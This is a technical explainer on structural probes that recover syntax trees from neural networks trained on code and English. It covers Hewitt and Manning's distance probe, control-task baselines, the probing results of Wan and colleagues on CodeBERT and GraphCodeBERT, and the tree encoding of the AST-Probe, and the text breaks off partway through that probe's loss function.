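# Recovering syntax trees from neural networks trained on code and formal languages

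## Syntax trees of code and the structural probe

A structural probe is a small learned map that tests whether the vectors inside a neural network encode the syntax tree of a text. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a sentence or program fit together, such as which words form a phrase or which operands belong to which operator. Most of the networks tested are language models, which learn from large bodies of text to fill in a missing word or predict the next one, without being given syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning (2019) devised the method for English in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, using trees that linguists had drawn by hand. From 2022 onwards, other researchers applied it to programming languages, and others have looked for trees in networks trained on artificial grammars, bracket strings and nested arithmetic. These settings need no human annotators,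 because either a parser computes the tree from the text or a grammar generates the text and its tree together.

### Tokens and hidden states

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The expression `a + b * c` has five, three names and two operators. (A long name such as `exit_code` may split into several pieces, in which case researchers usually average the vectors of the pieces.) Before the first layer the network looks up a vector for each token, its input embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The layers then rewrite these vectors one after another. For a transformer, the usual architecture of current language models, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, write this as

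$$H^{\ell} = \mathrm{Transformer}_{\ell}(H^{\ell-1})$$

where $H^{\ell}$ contains one vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. In each layer an operation called attention mixes into a token's vector some of the content of other tokens' vectors, so that by the middle layers the hidden state of `b` depends on the expression around it. The input embedding of `b` does not.

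In models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words, each token's hidden state can depend on the tokens before and after it. In GPT-style models, it can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state for `b` in `a + b * c` cannot reflect the `*` that follows.

### Grammars, trees and ambiguity

A context-free grammar generates the strings of a language. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of terminals, a separate set of non-terminals, a start symbol chosen from the non-terminals, and rules that each replace one non-terminal with a sequence of symbols. Terminals are the tokens of the finished string, and non-terminals are categories such as "expression" or "assignment" that appear only in the string's parse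 tree (or derivation tree). To generate a string, one begins with the start symbol and applies rules until only terminals remain. The parse tree records these replacements, with the start symbol at the root and the string's tokens as the leaves.

Here is a small grammar for arithmetic, in which the upright bar separates alternatives:

```
Expr → Expr + Expr | Expr * Expr | a | b | c
```

It generates `a + b * c` in two ways. One can expand the start symbol into a sum and then turn the right-hand part into a product, or begin with the product and turn its left-hand part into a sum. The string comes out the same, but the trees differ, and so does the arithmetic: with 2, 3 and 4 for the three names, one tree gives 14 and the other 20. A grammar under which some string has more than one tree is ambiguous. A programming language cannot tolerate that, so its designers write the precedence of the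 operators into the rules:

```
Expr   → Expr + Term | Term
Term   → Term * Factor | Factor
Factor → a | b | c
```

Designers of most programming languages set precedence rules that give `a + b * c` exactly one tree, with the product below the sum. English was not designed this way, and its sentences can have more than one tree. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person may be holding the telescope, so an annotator has to pick a tree.

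Precedence levels clutter the parse tree. In the tree of `a + b * c` the name `a` hangs below a Factor, a Term and an Expr that do nothing except pass it upwards. Compilers and other tools therefore work with an abstract syntax tree (AST), which keeps meaningful constructs such as sums, assignments and `if` statements as inner nodes and drops the rest. How much to drop is partly a matter of taste. In Python's own AST, whose node types the language documentation lists under *Abstract Grammar*, a binary operation is a node `BinOp(left, op, right)`, so the operator is a field of the inner node and has no leaf of its own. A study that probes every token of a program needs a place in the tree for every token, and it will keep operators as leaves. With that convention the trees of `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` look like this:

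```
  a + b * c               a * b + c

    sum                           sum
   / | \                         / | \
  a  +  product           product  +  c
         / | \             / | \
        b  *  c           a  *  b
```

The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them. In `a + b * c`, the path from `a` to `b` goes up to the sum, down to the product and down again to `b`, so the distance is 3. The names `b` and `c` share a parent, so their distance is 2. In `a * b + c`, the distance is 2 from `a` to `b` and 3 from `b` to `c`. The names occupy the same positions in both expressions, so a method that used only position would assign both the same distances and get at least one expression wrong.

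The distances between tokens depend on the choice of tree. In the full parse tree of `a + b * c` under the precedence grammar, `a` and `b` are 8 edges apart and `b` and `c` are 5, because the paths run through all the intermediate Factor and Term nodes. Here `b` is still closer to `c` than to `a`, but the distances themselves change.

Models that work from left to right have a further limit. The strings `a + b * c` and `a + b + c` begin with the same three tokens, so such a model computes identical hidden states for `a` and `b` in both. But the tree distance between `a` and `b` is 3 in the first string and 2 in the second, since Python groups additions from the left. A probe that uses only those two hidden states therefore cannot get both distances right.

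### The probe of 2019

Hewitt and Manning used dependency trees, in which each word is a node and each edge joins a word to the word it depends on. The companion essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food", although the chef is the one who has run out. The dependency tree reflects this by placing "chef" at distance 1 from "was" and "store" at distance 4. Because every word is a node, joining each pair of words at distance 1 recovers the whole tree, apart from the direction of its edges.

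The hypothesis was that some linear map of the hidden states reproduces these distances. Hidden states have to carry much besides syntax, so the raw distance between two of them mixes everything together. Hewitt and Manning therefore introduced a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and as many columns as a hidden state has numbers, and defined the squared distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

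That is, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by $B$, and add up the squares of the $k$ numbers that result. Training leaves the network as it is and adjusts only $B$, so as to minimise

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\big|$$

Here $d_T$ is the true tree distance, the outer sum runs over the training sentences, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps long sentences from dominating the total. Hewitt and Manning remark that an advantage of fitting distances is avoiding some somewhat arbitrary decisions by annotators, such as which word heads a prepositional phrase.

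Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance in their probe, but left the reason open. Google's PAIR research group later gave a geometric explanation. Suppose a node X has three neighbours P, Q and R. P and Q are 2 apart by way of X, so in ordinary Euclidean distance X has to sit exactly halfway along the straight line between them. The same goes for P and R, so Q and R fall on the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Any tree that branches contains this pattern, so no branching tree fits exactly into ordinary Euclidean distance. Squared distance can fit any tree exactly. If each edge is a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and each node sits at the sum of the edges on its path from the root, then two nodes differ only by the edges between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of that difference is the number of those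 edges. For example, the tree of `a + b * c` has six edges and needs six directions, and `a` and `b` are three edges apart, so the squared distance between their points is 3.

Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict depth, the number of edges between a word and the root. It has its own matrix $B$, trained so that the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$ approximates the depth of word $i$. Depth supplies the missing direction of the edges, since the deeper of two connected words is the dependent.

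Predicted distances are never exactly 1, so the rule for recovering the tree has to allow for error. Hewitt and Manning take the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total length, and measure the share of its edges that are also in the true tree. They also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which depends only on how the two sets of distances order the word pairs. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with trees drawn by annotators.

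They probed two English models, BERT and the slightly older ELMo, whose recurrent layers pass information along the sentence word by word. For comparison, they used vectors from several sources that could not have learned to parse, and a simple chain that links each word to the next.

| What the tree comes from | Correct edges (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of adjacent words, no vectors | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
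| ELMo's input embeddings, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of those embeddings, nearer words weighted more | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same embeddings through a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

BERT-large beats the best baseline by 22.7 points on correct edges, but by much less on the correlation. An untrained recurrent layer already reaches a correlation of 0.73, so a study that reports only a correlation gives weaker evidence that a model has learned syntax. Hewitt and Manning also varied $k$ and found no gain in correct edges beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 768 or 1,024. The syntactic subspace, the part of the space that holds the tree, is therefore small.

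The structural probe is not the best parser one could put on top of BERT, and Hewitt and Manning did not claim it was. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared it with a conventional parser that had the same small number of parameters, and the parser recovered more correct edges in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The probe's squared-distance form therefore probably misses some syntax that a parser of the same size can find. The probe tests a stricter claim, that one fixed geometry encodes the distances between all pairs of words at once.

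Researchers still use the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits the same kind of map with $k = 64$. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* for five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They scored each grammatical relation separately and found that the probe did well on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries but badly on the link between a main verb and an adverbial clause. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the related words, then levelled off.

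Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large tended to link words simply because they were close together. When adverbs were inserted between a subject and its verb, three words of separation cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For dependencies at depth 10, the probe did no better than the raw hidden states with no map. Overall, the probes still clearly beat the baselines. But long distances and deep nesting are common in programs, where dozens of tokens may separate an opening bracket from its partner, so code tests the method under the conditions where it is weakest on English.

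### From words to leaves

Moving to code also changes what the probe can recover. The words of a sentence are the nodes of its dependency tree, whereas the tokens of a program are only the leaves of its AST. A sum or an assignment is an inner node with no token of its own, so it has no hidden state.

The distance hypothesis still holds when the tokens are only the leaves of the AST. If one embeds the whole AST with a separate direction for each edge and then deletes the inner nodes, the squared distances between the leaves are still the tree distances. However, no edge joins two leaves, so the smallest possible distance between two tokens is 2, and the tree cannot be recovered by joining tokens at distance 1. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022), which fitted the first distance probe to models of code, repeats the argument that distance 1 identifies neighbours, although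 the sibling leaves `for` and `in` are 2 apart in its own worked example. This error does not affect the training objective, which needs only the distances.

A minimum spanning tree over the tokens fails as well, even when every distance is perfect. In `a + b * c` the pairs at distance 2 are `a` with `+`, and any two of `b`, `*` and `c`. All other pairs are at distance 3. Connecting five tokens takes four edges, and the cheapest total is 9, three edges of length 2 and one of length 3. The plain chain from left to right achieves it:

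```
a + b * c:   a –2– + –3– b –2– * –2– c     total 9
a * b + c:   a –2– * –2– b –3– + –2– c     total 9
```

For `a * b + c` the same chain is again a minimum spanning tree. The procedure may thus return one and the same shape for two expressions with different syntax, and in neither case does the result contain a sum, a product or any grouping. (There are ties, so an algorithm might return some other tree of total length 9, but that one would lack inner nodes too.)

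The full table of distances contains more information than its minimum spanning tree. Exact distances between leaves determine how the tree branches, but not which node is the root or how the nodes are labeled. For `a + b * c`, they imply one inner node with `a` and `+` attached, joined to another with `b`, `*` and `c`. If the second node were the root, `a +` would be a small group inside a larger construct, but every distance would be the same. Two leaves attached to the same node are at distance 2 whether that node is a product or a function call.

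Researchers therefore rebuild the trees of code in other ways. One method cuts the sequence between the two adjacent tokens that are furthest apart, then repeats this on each piece until only single tokens remain. In `a + b * c` the adjacent distances are 2, 3, 2 and 2, so the first cut falls between `+` and `b`. This correctly isolates `b * c`, but it also produces a group `a +` that the AST doesn't contain, because a cut always makes two parts and the sum has three children. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado deal with this by first converting the AST, reversibly, into a tree in which every inner node has two children. Their probe then predicts the relative height at which each pair of adjacent tokens meets in that tree, and predicts the labels separately.

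### What a probe could learn by itself

A high score alone does not show that the network encodes syntax. The tokens contain everything a parser needs, and the hidden states generally still contain the identity of the tokens. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input without loss. If anything, this problem is worse for code. For English, the probe would have to learn a messy approximation, but programming languages have exact parsing algorithms, and a large enough probe could come close to one without any help from the network.

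One safeguard is to keep the probe simple. The matrix $B$ acts on two hidden states at a time, without access to the tokens between them, so it cannot run a parser. Hewitt and Manning tested this on ELMo's input embeddings, where the probe recovered only 26.8 per cent of the edges, well below the chain baseline.

The other safeguard is to fit the same probe to an untrained baseline, either the input embeddings or a network with random weights, and count only the improvement over it. The input embeddings show how well the probe can recover the tree from each token's identity, and from its position if the embedding includes it. In code, the probe probably does quite well with these alone, since keywords and punctuation mark constructs explicitly. A random network also combines information from surrounding tokens, though it hasn't learned how. In the table above, this improved the probe's results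 considerably, so the random network is the more demanding baseline and the first one to look for in a probing study.

Hewitt and Liang added a third check, the control task. They took a linguistic task, such as assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech, and replaced the true answers with random ones, fixed once for each word type. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task,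 but the larger one's accuracy could owe much more to memorisation.

They built a similar control for dependency edges, in which each word type attaches at random to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on this random task and 92.3 per cent on the real one. Ranking a network's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. ELMo's first layer had the higher part-of-speech accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but its second had the higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to extract from the first. Dropout, the usual remedy for an oversized probe, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

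*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to assigning each word type a fixed random label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same label, so the task becomes trivial memorisation and does not resemble language. The objection also applies to code, where a name like `x` appears in many kinds of construct. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also assign one output to each word, while a distance probe outputs a number for every pair of tokens, so tree distance needs a new control. For the structural probe, an untrained baseline is more readily available.

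Researchers expected programs and artificial grammars to make a cleaner test than English because a parser or generating grammar determines one correct tree for each string. Scores on English also reflect annotators' mistakes and disputed conventions. An artificial grammar also lets researchers generate as many strings as they need, at any nesting depth, including pairs like `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` that have different trees but the same variable names in the same positions.

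## Tree distance in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

The first probes of code models tested for single facts about a program, not for its whole tree. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a token's AST node type from its hidden state alone. They took 10,000 examples from Java methods, split equally among 20 node types, so chance accuracy was 5 per cent. The classifier was 89.45 per cent accurate on CodeBERT, which was trained on code and its documentation, and 89.90 per cent accurate on BERT, which was trained on English. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that the code models had learned less than expected. But the node type of many tokens can also be predicted from the token itself, as it mostly can for `=`, and a classifier trained on the input embeddings would have shown how many. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in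 *INSPECT*, tested eight code models on 15 tasks and again found BERT competitive on some of the tasks.

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) came closer to recovering the tree. One of its eight tasks was to predict which of the 15 most frequent routes, such as "first child, second child, first child", led from the root to a given token. Linear classifiers on two code models, PLBART and CodeT5, were wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, and BERT did worse than the code models. The middle layers, roughly 4 to 10, gave the best results on syntax. Masking keywords in the code made little difference, but masking punctuation hurt the scores on nearly every task and brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below it. These models' syntactic information therefore depends heavily on brackets, commas and semicolons, and a probe that does well on input embeddings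 alone may be relying on them too.

### The distance probe on code

In 2022 Wan and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's distance probe to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both models have 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states. Both were trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub in six programming languages, with predicting masked tokens as a main task. GraphCodeBERT was also trained to predict data flow, meaning which variable a value comes from. In both models a token's hidden state can depend on the tokens after it, so the limit on left-to-right models does not apply.

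Wan and colleagues took Python, Java and PHP code from CodeSearchNet and averaged the vectors of any token that the model had split into pieces. They left the probe's formula and training objective as they were. The target was now the number of edges between two leaves of the AST, and they limited snippets to 100 tokens when fitting the matrix $B$. As in the English experiments, the score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, averaged over snippets of 5 to 50 tokens. For comparison they fitted the same probe to CodeBERT's input embeddings. These are the results for Python:

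| Vectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

Layer 5 was the best layer in both models. Wan and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden layers preserve the syntax of code well.

GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT at every layer and in all three languages, and the researchers took this as a sign that training a model on syntax helps. But the difference at the best layer was only 0.01, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Moreover, GraphCodeBERT's extra training concerned data flow, which is not syntax. In the two lines `x = 0` and `y = x`, data flow links the two occurrences of `x`, which are in different statements and far apart in the AST. GraphCodeBERT also scored lowest of the four models in Karmakar and Robbes's node-type task, at 85.50 per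 cent.

The more important comparison is with the input embeddings. They already reach 0.60 without any information about the surrounding tokens. These embeddings probably include each token's position, and position goes a long way under this measure. Take a rule that ignores syntax and sets the distance between two tokens to the number of steps between them in the text. In `a * b + c`, rank the other four tokens by their distance from `a`, once by this rule and once by the tree, and correlate the two rankings. Do the same from each of the other tokens and average the five results:

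| From token | Steps in the text | Edges in the tree | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.89 |
| `*` | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.94 |
| `b` | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.00 |
| `+` | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 0.54 |
| `c` | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 0.77 |

The average is 0.63. It is also 0.63 for `a + b * c`, because its tree is the mirror image of this one. The rule gives both expressions the same distances, yet it scores about as well here as the input embeddings did on real Python. Real snippets are longer, so the rule might do better or worse on them. Wan and colleagues did not test it, but Hewitt and Manning tested a chain of adjacent words on English, and it scored 0.58.

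The network therefore adds the rise from 0.60 to 0.85, and some of that rise may not come from learning either. In the English experiments, a recurrent layer with random weights raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73. Wan and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, so their results cannot show how much of the 0.25 gain CodeBERT learned from code. There is some indirect evidence for learning in *AST-Probe*, where Hernández López and colleagues later fitted their own probe to a CodeBERT with random weights and found it barely better than the input embeddings. But their probe predicts labelled trees, and a random network that does poorly on that task could still do well on rank correlation.

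A high correlation also does not show that a probe recovers the tree. For English, the probe of BERT-base scored 0.85 on correlation, the same as CodeBERT on Python, but Hewitt and Manning also reported that 79.8 per cent of the edges were right. Wan and colleagues report no such figure, and the spanning tree method used for English does not work on the leaves of an AST, because no two leaves are less than 2 edges apart. In a 50-token function, most pairs of tokens belong to different statements, so a probe can score well on rank correlation by separating the statements and still get the grouping inside each expression wrong. Whether `b` goes with `*` or with `+` affects only a few of the 1,225 pairs.

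The average excludes snippets longer than 50 tokens, and so leaves out long functions. The probe would probably have the most trouble with these, since it is weak on long distances and deep nesting in English. The snippets also come from the corpus on which both models were trained. The trees were not in the training data, so the models cannot have memorised them, but their hidden states may be better organised for familiar code than for new code.

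### Attention and shared parents

Wan and colleagues also studied attention. Each layer of the two models has 12 attention heads. To compute a token's new vector, a head gives every token in the snippet a weight that determines how much it contributes, and these weights add up to 1. Wan and colleagues ran 5,000 snippets through the models and picked out every pair of tokens with a weight above 0.3, a cut-off that later research disputes. They then counted how many of these pairs have the same parent in the AST, leaving out pairs of adjacent tokens.

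The share was 67.25 per cent in the first head of CodeBERT's layer 11 and 59 per cent in the best head of GraphCodeBERT. Each figure is the highest among the model's 144 heads, and Wan and colleagues do not report how often two random tokens have the same parent. The result still makes it plausible that some heads connect tokens within a construct. For example, in the statement `if exit_code is not None`, a head in layer 5 of CodeBERT strongly linked `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None`, which all lie in the same branch of the tree.

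### Trees without training

A probe is trained on true trees, so its results may partly reflect what the probe itself learned. The third experiment avoids this problem by fitting no parameters. It uses only the distance between each pair of adjacent tokens, repeatedly splitting the snippet at the largest distance to produce an unlabeled binary tree.

Wan and colleagues tried two sources for the distances. One was the hidden states themselves, with all 768 numbers and no matrix $B$. The other was attention: if two neighbouring tokens place their weights on the same tokens, they probably belong to the same construct. To compare the weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of one token with the weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of the next, they used two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon and the Hellinger distance. The second is

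$$\mathrm{HEL}(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

The baselines are trees built by rules that ignore the code's content. A right-branching tree splits off the first token, then the next, and so on, so each group runs from some token to the end of the snippet. This suits code fairly well, because a block inside a loop inside a function often ends where the function ends. A left-branching tree splits off tokens starting from the end, and a random tree splits at random positions. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted groups that are in the true tree) and recall (the share of true groups that are in the predicted tree). The last column gives the score for assignments alone.

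| Source of the tree (Python) | F1 | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 16.93 | 12.98 |
| Left-branching | 18.49 | 5.78 |
| Right-branching | 26.36 | 8.34 |
| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 19.13 | 18.68 |
| CodeBERT, attention | 45.37 | 70.47 |
| GraphCodeBERT, attention | 51.34 | 72.88 |
| CodeBERT, attention, with right-branching bias | 50.18 | 56.12 |
| GraphCodeBERT, attention, with right-branching bias | 54.80 | 76.10 |

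The bias in the last two rows makes early cuts more likely, which pushes the tree towards right-branching. For a snippet with $m$ gaps between tokens, it adds to the distance $d_i$ at gap $i$ an amount that shrinks steadily from left to right:

$$\hat{d}_i = d_i + \lambda \, \bar{d} \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in the snippet, and Wan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. (Their printed equation has $i-1$ in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero at the first gap. They call the term linear, so this is probably the form they meant.) Applied to the true tree distances between adjacent tokens, the bias has these effects:

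```
a + b * c:   2, 3, 2, 2   becomes   4.25, 4.50, 2.75, 2.00
a * b + c:   2, 2, 3, 2   becomes   4.25, 3.50, 3.75, 2.00
```

In `a + b * c`, the largest value stays at the second gap, so the first cut still isolates `b * c`. In `a * b + c`, the largest value moves from the third gap to the first, so the algorithm cuts off `a` and breaks up the product, even though the original distances were perfect. A bias this strong therefore helps with right-branching code but hurts with left-branching code.

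With the bias, the overall score rose by 4.81 points for CodeBERT and 3.46 for GraphCodeBERT. Wan and colleagues inferred that the models do not fully capture the rightward lean of ASTs, since otherwise the bias would have added nothing. They also noted that the score for assignments fell, and suggested that assignments do not lean to the right, but that score fell only in CodeBERT and rose in GraphCodeBERT. The bias was also not the only change for GraphCodeBERT, because its tree without the bias came from a single head in layer 8 and its tree with the bias came from the average of all heads in layer 9.

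### How far the tree scores can be trusted

To score a recovered tree against the AST, Wan and colleagues turn every inner node of both trees into a pair of leaves and compare the pairs. Where a node covers several leaves, they may draw one of the pair at random, so a correct group may apparently count as a miss. Hernández López and colleagues object to this randomness and also to comparing an AST with an unlabelled binary tree, which they say makes the score difficult to interpret.

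The mismatch between the trees also keeps the maximum F1 below 100. A binary tree over five tokens always has four inner nodes, while the AST of `a + b * c` has two, the sum and the product. Even if the predicted tree contains both, only two of its four groups are right, so precision is 50 per cent, recall is 100 per cent, and F1 is 66.7. A function call with ten arguments lowers the maximum further, because the algorithm adds a group that is not in the AST for every extra cut. Wan and colleagues do not report the best score that a binary tree could reach on their data, so we cannot tell how close 54.80 comes to it. The predicted trees also have no labels, so precision for a single construct, such as assignments, has no clear meaning. The scores reported for single constructs are probably the share of true instances that the predicted tree contains.

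None of this is likely to erase the lead over the baselines. Random draws should mostly average out over a test set, and the ceiling applies to every binary tree. Without the bias, the models beat right-branching trees by 19 and 25 points. But the comparison also favours the models because Wan and colleagues report only their best performance across many settings, while a right-branching tree has no settings to choose from. Attention alone gives 312 settings (12 heads and their average in each of 12 layers, under two measures), and they do not mention separate data for choosing among them. Choosing the best setting requires the true trees, so the method uses some supervision even though it has no parameters to train.

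The input embeddings are also a poor baseline for the models' best results, which came from attention, because there is no attention before the first layer. The natural baseline would be the attention of a CodeBERT with random weights, with the same search over heads and layers. It would show how much of the score comes from token identity and position, which influence attention weights even without training. Wan and colleagues did not run this baseline.

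The experiments also differ in which layers show the most syntax. The distance probe did best on layer 5, the heads that most often link tokens with a shared parent are in layers 11 and 12, and the best trees came from layers 8 and 9. Hidden states and attention weights are different quantities, so their peaks need not coincide, but the mismatch means that the tree scores don't confirm the distance probe's result. Wan and colleagues could have linked the two directly by running their cutting algorithm on the distances that the fitted probe predicts, since the algorithm works on any list of distances between adjacent tokens. This would have given them trees to score in addition to the correlation of 0.85.

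They found instead that the raw hidden states gave worse trees than attention, and concluded that attention is the better source for parsing. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that the hidden states did worse because syntax takes up only a small part of the 768 dimensions and the raw distance mixes it with everything else. If so, the comparison underestimated how well the hidden states can recover trees, and distances should be measured inside the syntactic subspace, which has to be found first.

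## The AST-Probe: recovering whole labelled trees

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado built the AST-Probe to find that subspace and rebuild complete ASTs from it, including the inner nodes and their labels. Trees differ in shape and size, but a linear map of the hidden states returns a fixed number of values for each token, so it cannot output a tree directly. Before training, they therefore convert each AST into three lists, with one entry for each token or for each gap between neighbouring tokens. The conversion loses no information, so a probe that predicts all three lists correctly recovers the exact AST.

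### From a tree to three lists

Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018) devised the encoding in *Straight to the Tree* for a parser of English and Chinese sentences. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado illustrate it for code with the `else` branch of a Python `if` statement, which contains two statements:

```
selected = element
break
```

They obtain the AST from tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool whose trees keep operators, brackets and keywords as leaves:

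```
block
├── expression_statement
│   └── assignment
│       ├── selected
│       ├── =
│       └── element
└── break_statement
    └── break
```

The first step is to turn this into a binary tree, where every inner node has exactly two children. That takes three rules:

- If an inner node has only one child, and that child is also an inner node, merge the two under a joint label. Here `expression_statement` and `assignment` become one node.
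- If a node has more than two children, add nodes with an empty label, ∅, until every node has two. The assignment has three children, so `selected` stays on the left and a new ∅ node takes `=` and `element`.
- If an inner node contains nothing but a single token, delete the node and write its label on the token. `break_statement` disappears from the tree, and `break` now carries its label.

The result is this tree:

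```
block
├── expression_statement-assignment
│   ├── selected
│   └── ∅
│       ├── =
│       └── element
└── break   (label: break_statement)
```

The second step turns the binary tree into the lists $d$, $c$ and $u$. The four tokens have three gaps between them. For each gap, $d$ records the height of the lowest node that contains the tokens on both sides, and $c$ records that node's label. A token has height 0, and an inner node is one higher than the higher of its two children.

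| Gap | Lowest shared node | $d$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `selected`, `=` | the assignment | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
| `=`, `element` | the added node | 1 | ∅ |
| `element`, `break` | the block | 3 | block |

The list $u$ has one entry per token and holds the labels from the third rule, so here it is (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement). A binary tree over $n$ tokens has $n-1$ inner nodes, and each of them belongs to exactly one of the $n-1$ gaps, so $d$ and $c$ together cover every inner node. (The algorithm printed in the paper builds $c$ by appending the right-hand part of $d$. This is a misprint for the right-hand part of $c$, which is what Shen and colleagues have.)

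To get the tree back, one applies the cutting procedure that Wan and colleagues used, with the values of $d$ as the distances:

1. The largest value in (2, 1, 3) is the 3, so the first cut separates `break` from the other three tokens. The node at this cut is a block.
2. The remaining values are (2, 1). The cut at the 2 separates `selected` from `= element`, and its node is an expression_statement-assignment.
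3. The last cut separates `=` from `element` under a node labelled ∅.
4. Removing the ∅ node attaches `=` and `element` directly to the assignment. Splitting the joint label puts the expression_statement back above the assignment, and the entry in $u$ puts a break_statement back above `break`.

Wan and colleagues had no labels, so they could not tell real groups from those that the cutting adds. The AST-Probe labels the added groups ∅ so that they can be removed, which means a perfect prediction scores 100 per cent. For `a + b * c`, the lists are $d$ = (4, 3, 2, 1) and $c$ = (sum, ∅, product, ∅). The second entry of $c$ marks the group `+ b * c` for removal, which leaves the sum with its three proper children. For `a * b + c`, the lists are $d$ = (2, 1, 3, 1) and $c$ = (product, ∅, sum, ∅). *CoHalLo* (2025), a method for locating hallucinations in model-written code, later reused the three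 lists.

### Learning the subspace

Only the order of the numbers in $d$ affects the tree. Predicting (5, 4, 9) gives the same tree as (2, 1, 3), so a probe has to rank the gaps correctly but doesn't have to reproduce their heights.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado assume that the 768-dimensional space of a layer contains a smaller subspace $S$ that holds the syntax. Every hidden state then splits into a part inside $S$ and a part at right angles to it:

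$$h_i = P_S(h_i) + P_{S^\perp}(h_i)$$

To describe $S$ they use a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and 768 columns, as in the structural probe, but they require the rows to have length 1 and to stand at right angles to one another. The $k$ numbers in $s_i = Bh_i$ are then the coordinates of the first part, which they call the token's syntactic vector. The probe makes all its predictions from these vectors:

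- The predicted height at the gap between tokens $i-1$ and $i$ is $\hat{d}_i = \|s_{i-1} - s_i\|^2$.
- For the label of the gap, the probe has one learned vector for each possible label in $c$. It takes the dot product of each with the difference $s_{i-1} - s_i$ and picks the label with the highest result.
- For the label of a token, it does the same with $s_i$ itself and a second set of learned vectors, one for each possible label in $u$.

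The length of the step from one token to the next thus gives the height of the node where the two tokens meet, and its direction gives the type of that node. For example, the step from `element` to `break` should be long and point in the direction for blocks.

Unlike Hewitt and Manning's probe, the AST-Probe uses only the distances between neighbouring tokens. It therefore tests a weaker claim about the geometry, though it has to produce a complete labelled tree.

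Training minimises the sum of four terms:

$$L = L_d + L_c + L_u + \lambda \, \|BB^{T} - I\|_F^2$$

The first term compares every pair of gaps and penalises the probe if it puts them in the wrong order, or in the right order by a margin of less than 1:

$$L_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{sign}(d_i - d_j)\,(\hat{d}_i - \hat{d}_j)\big)$$

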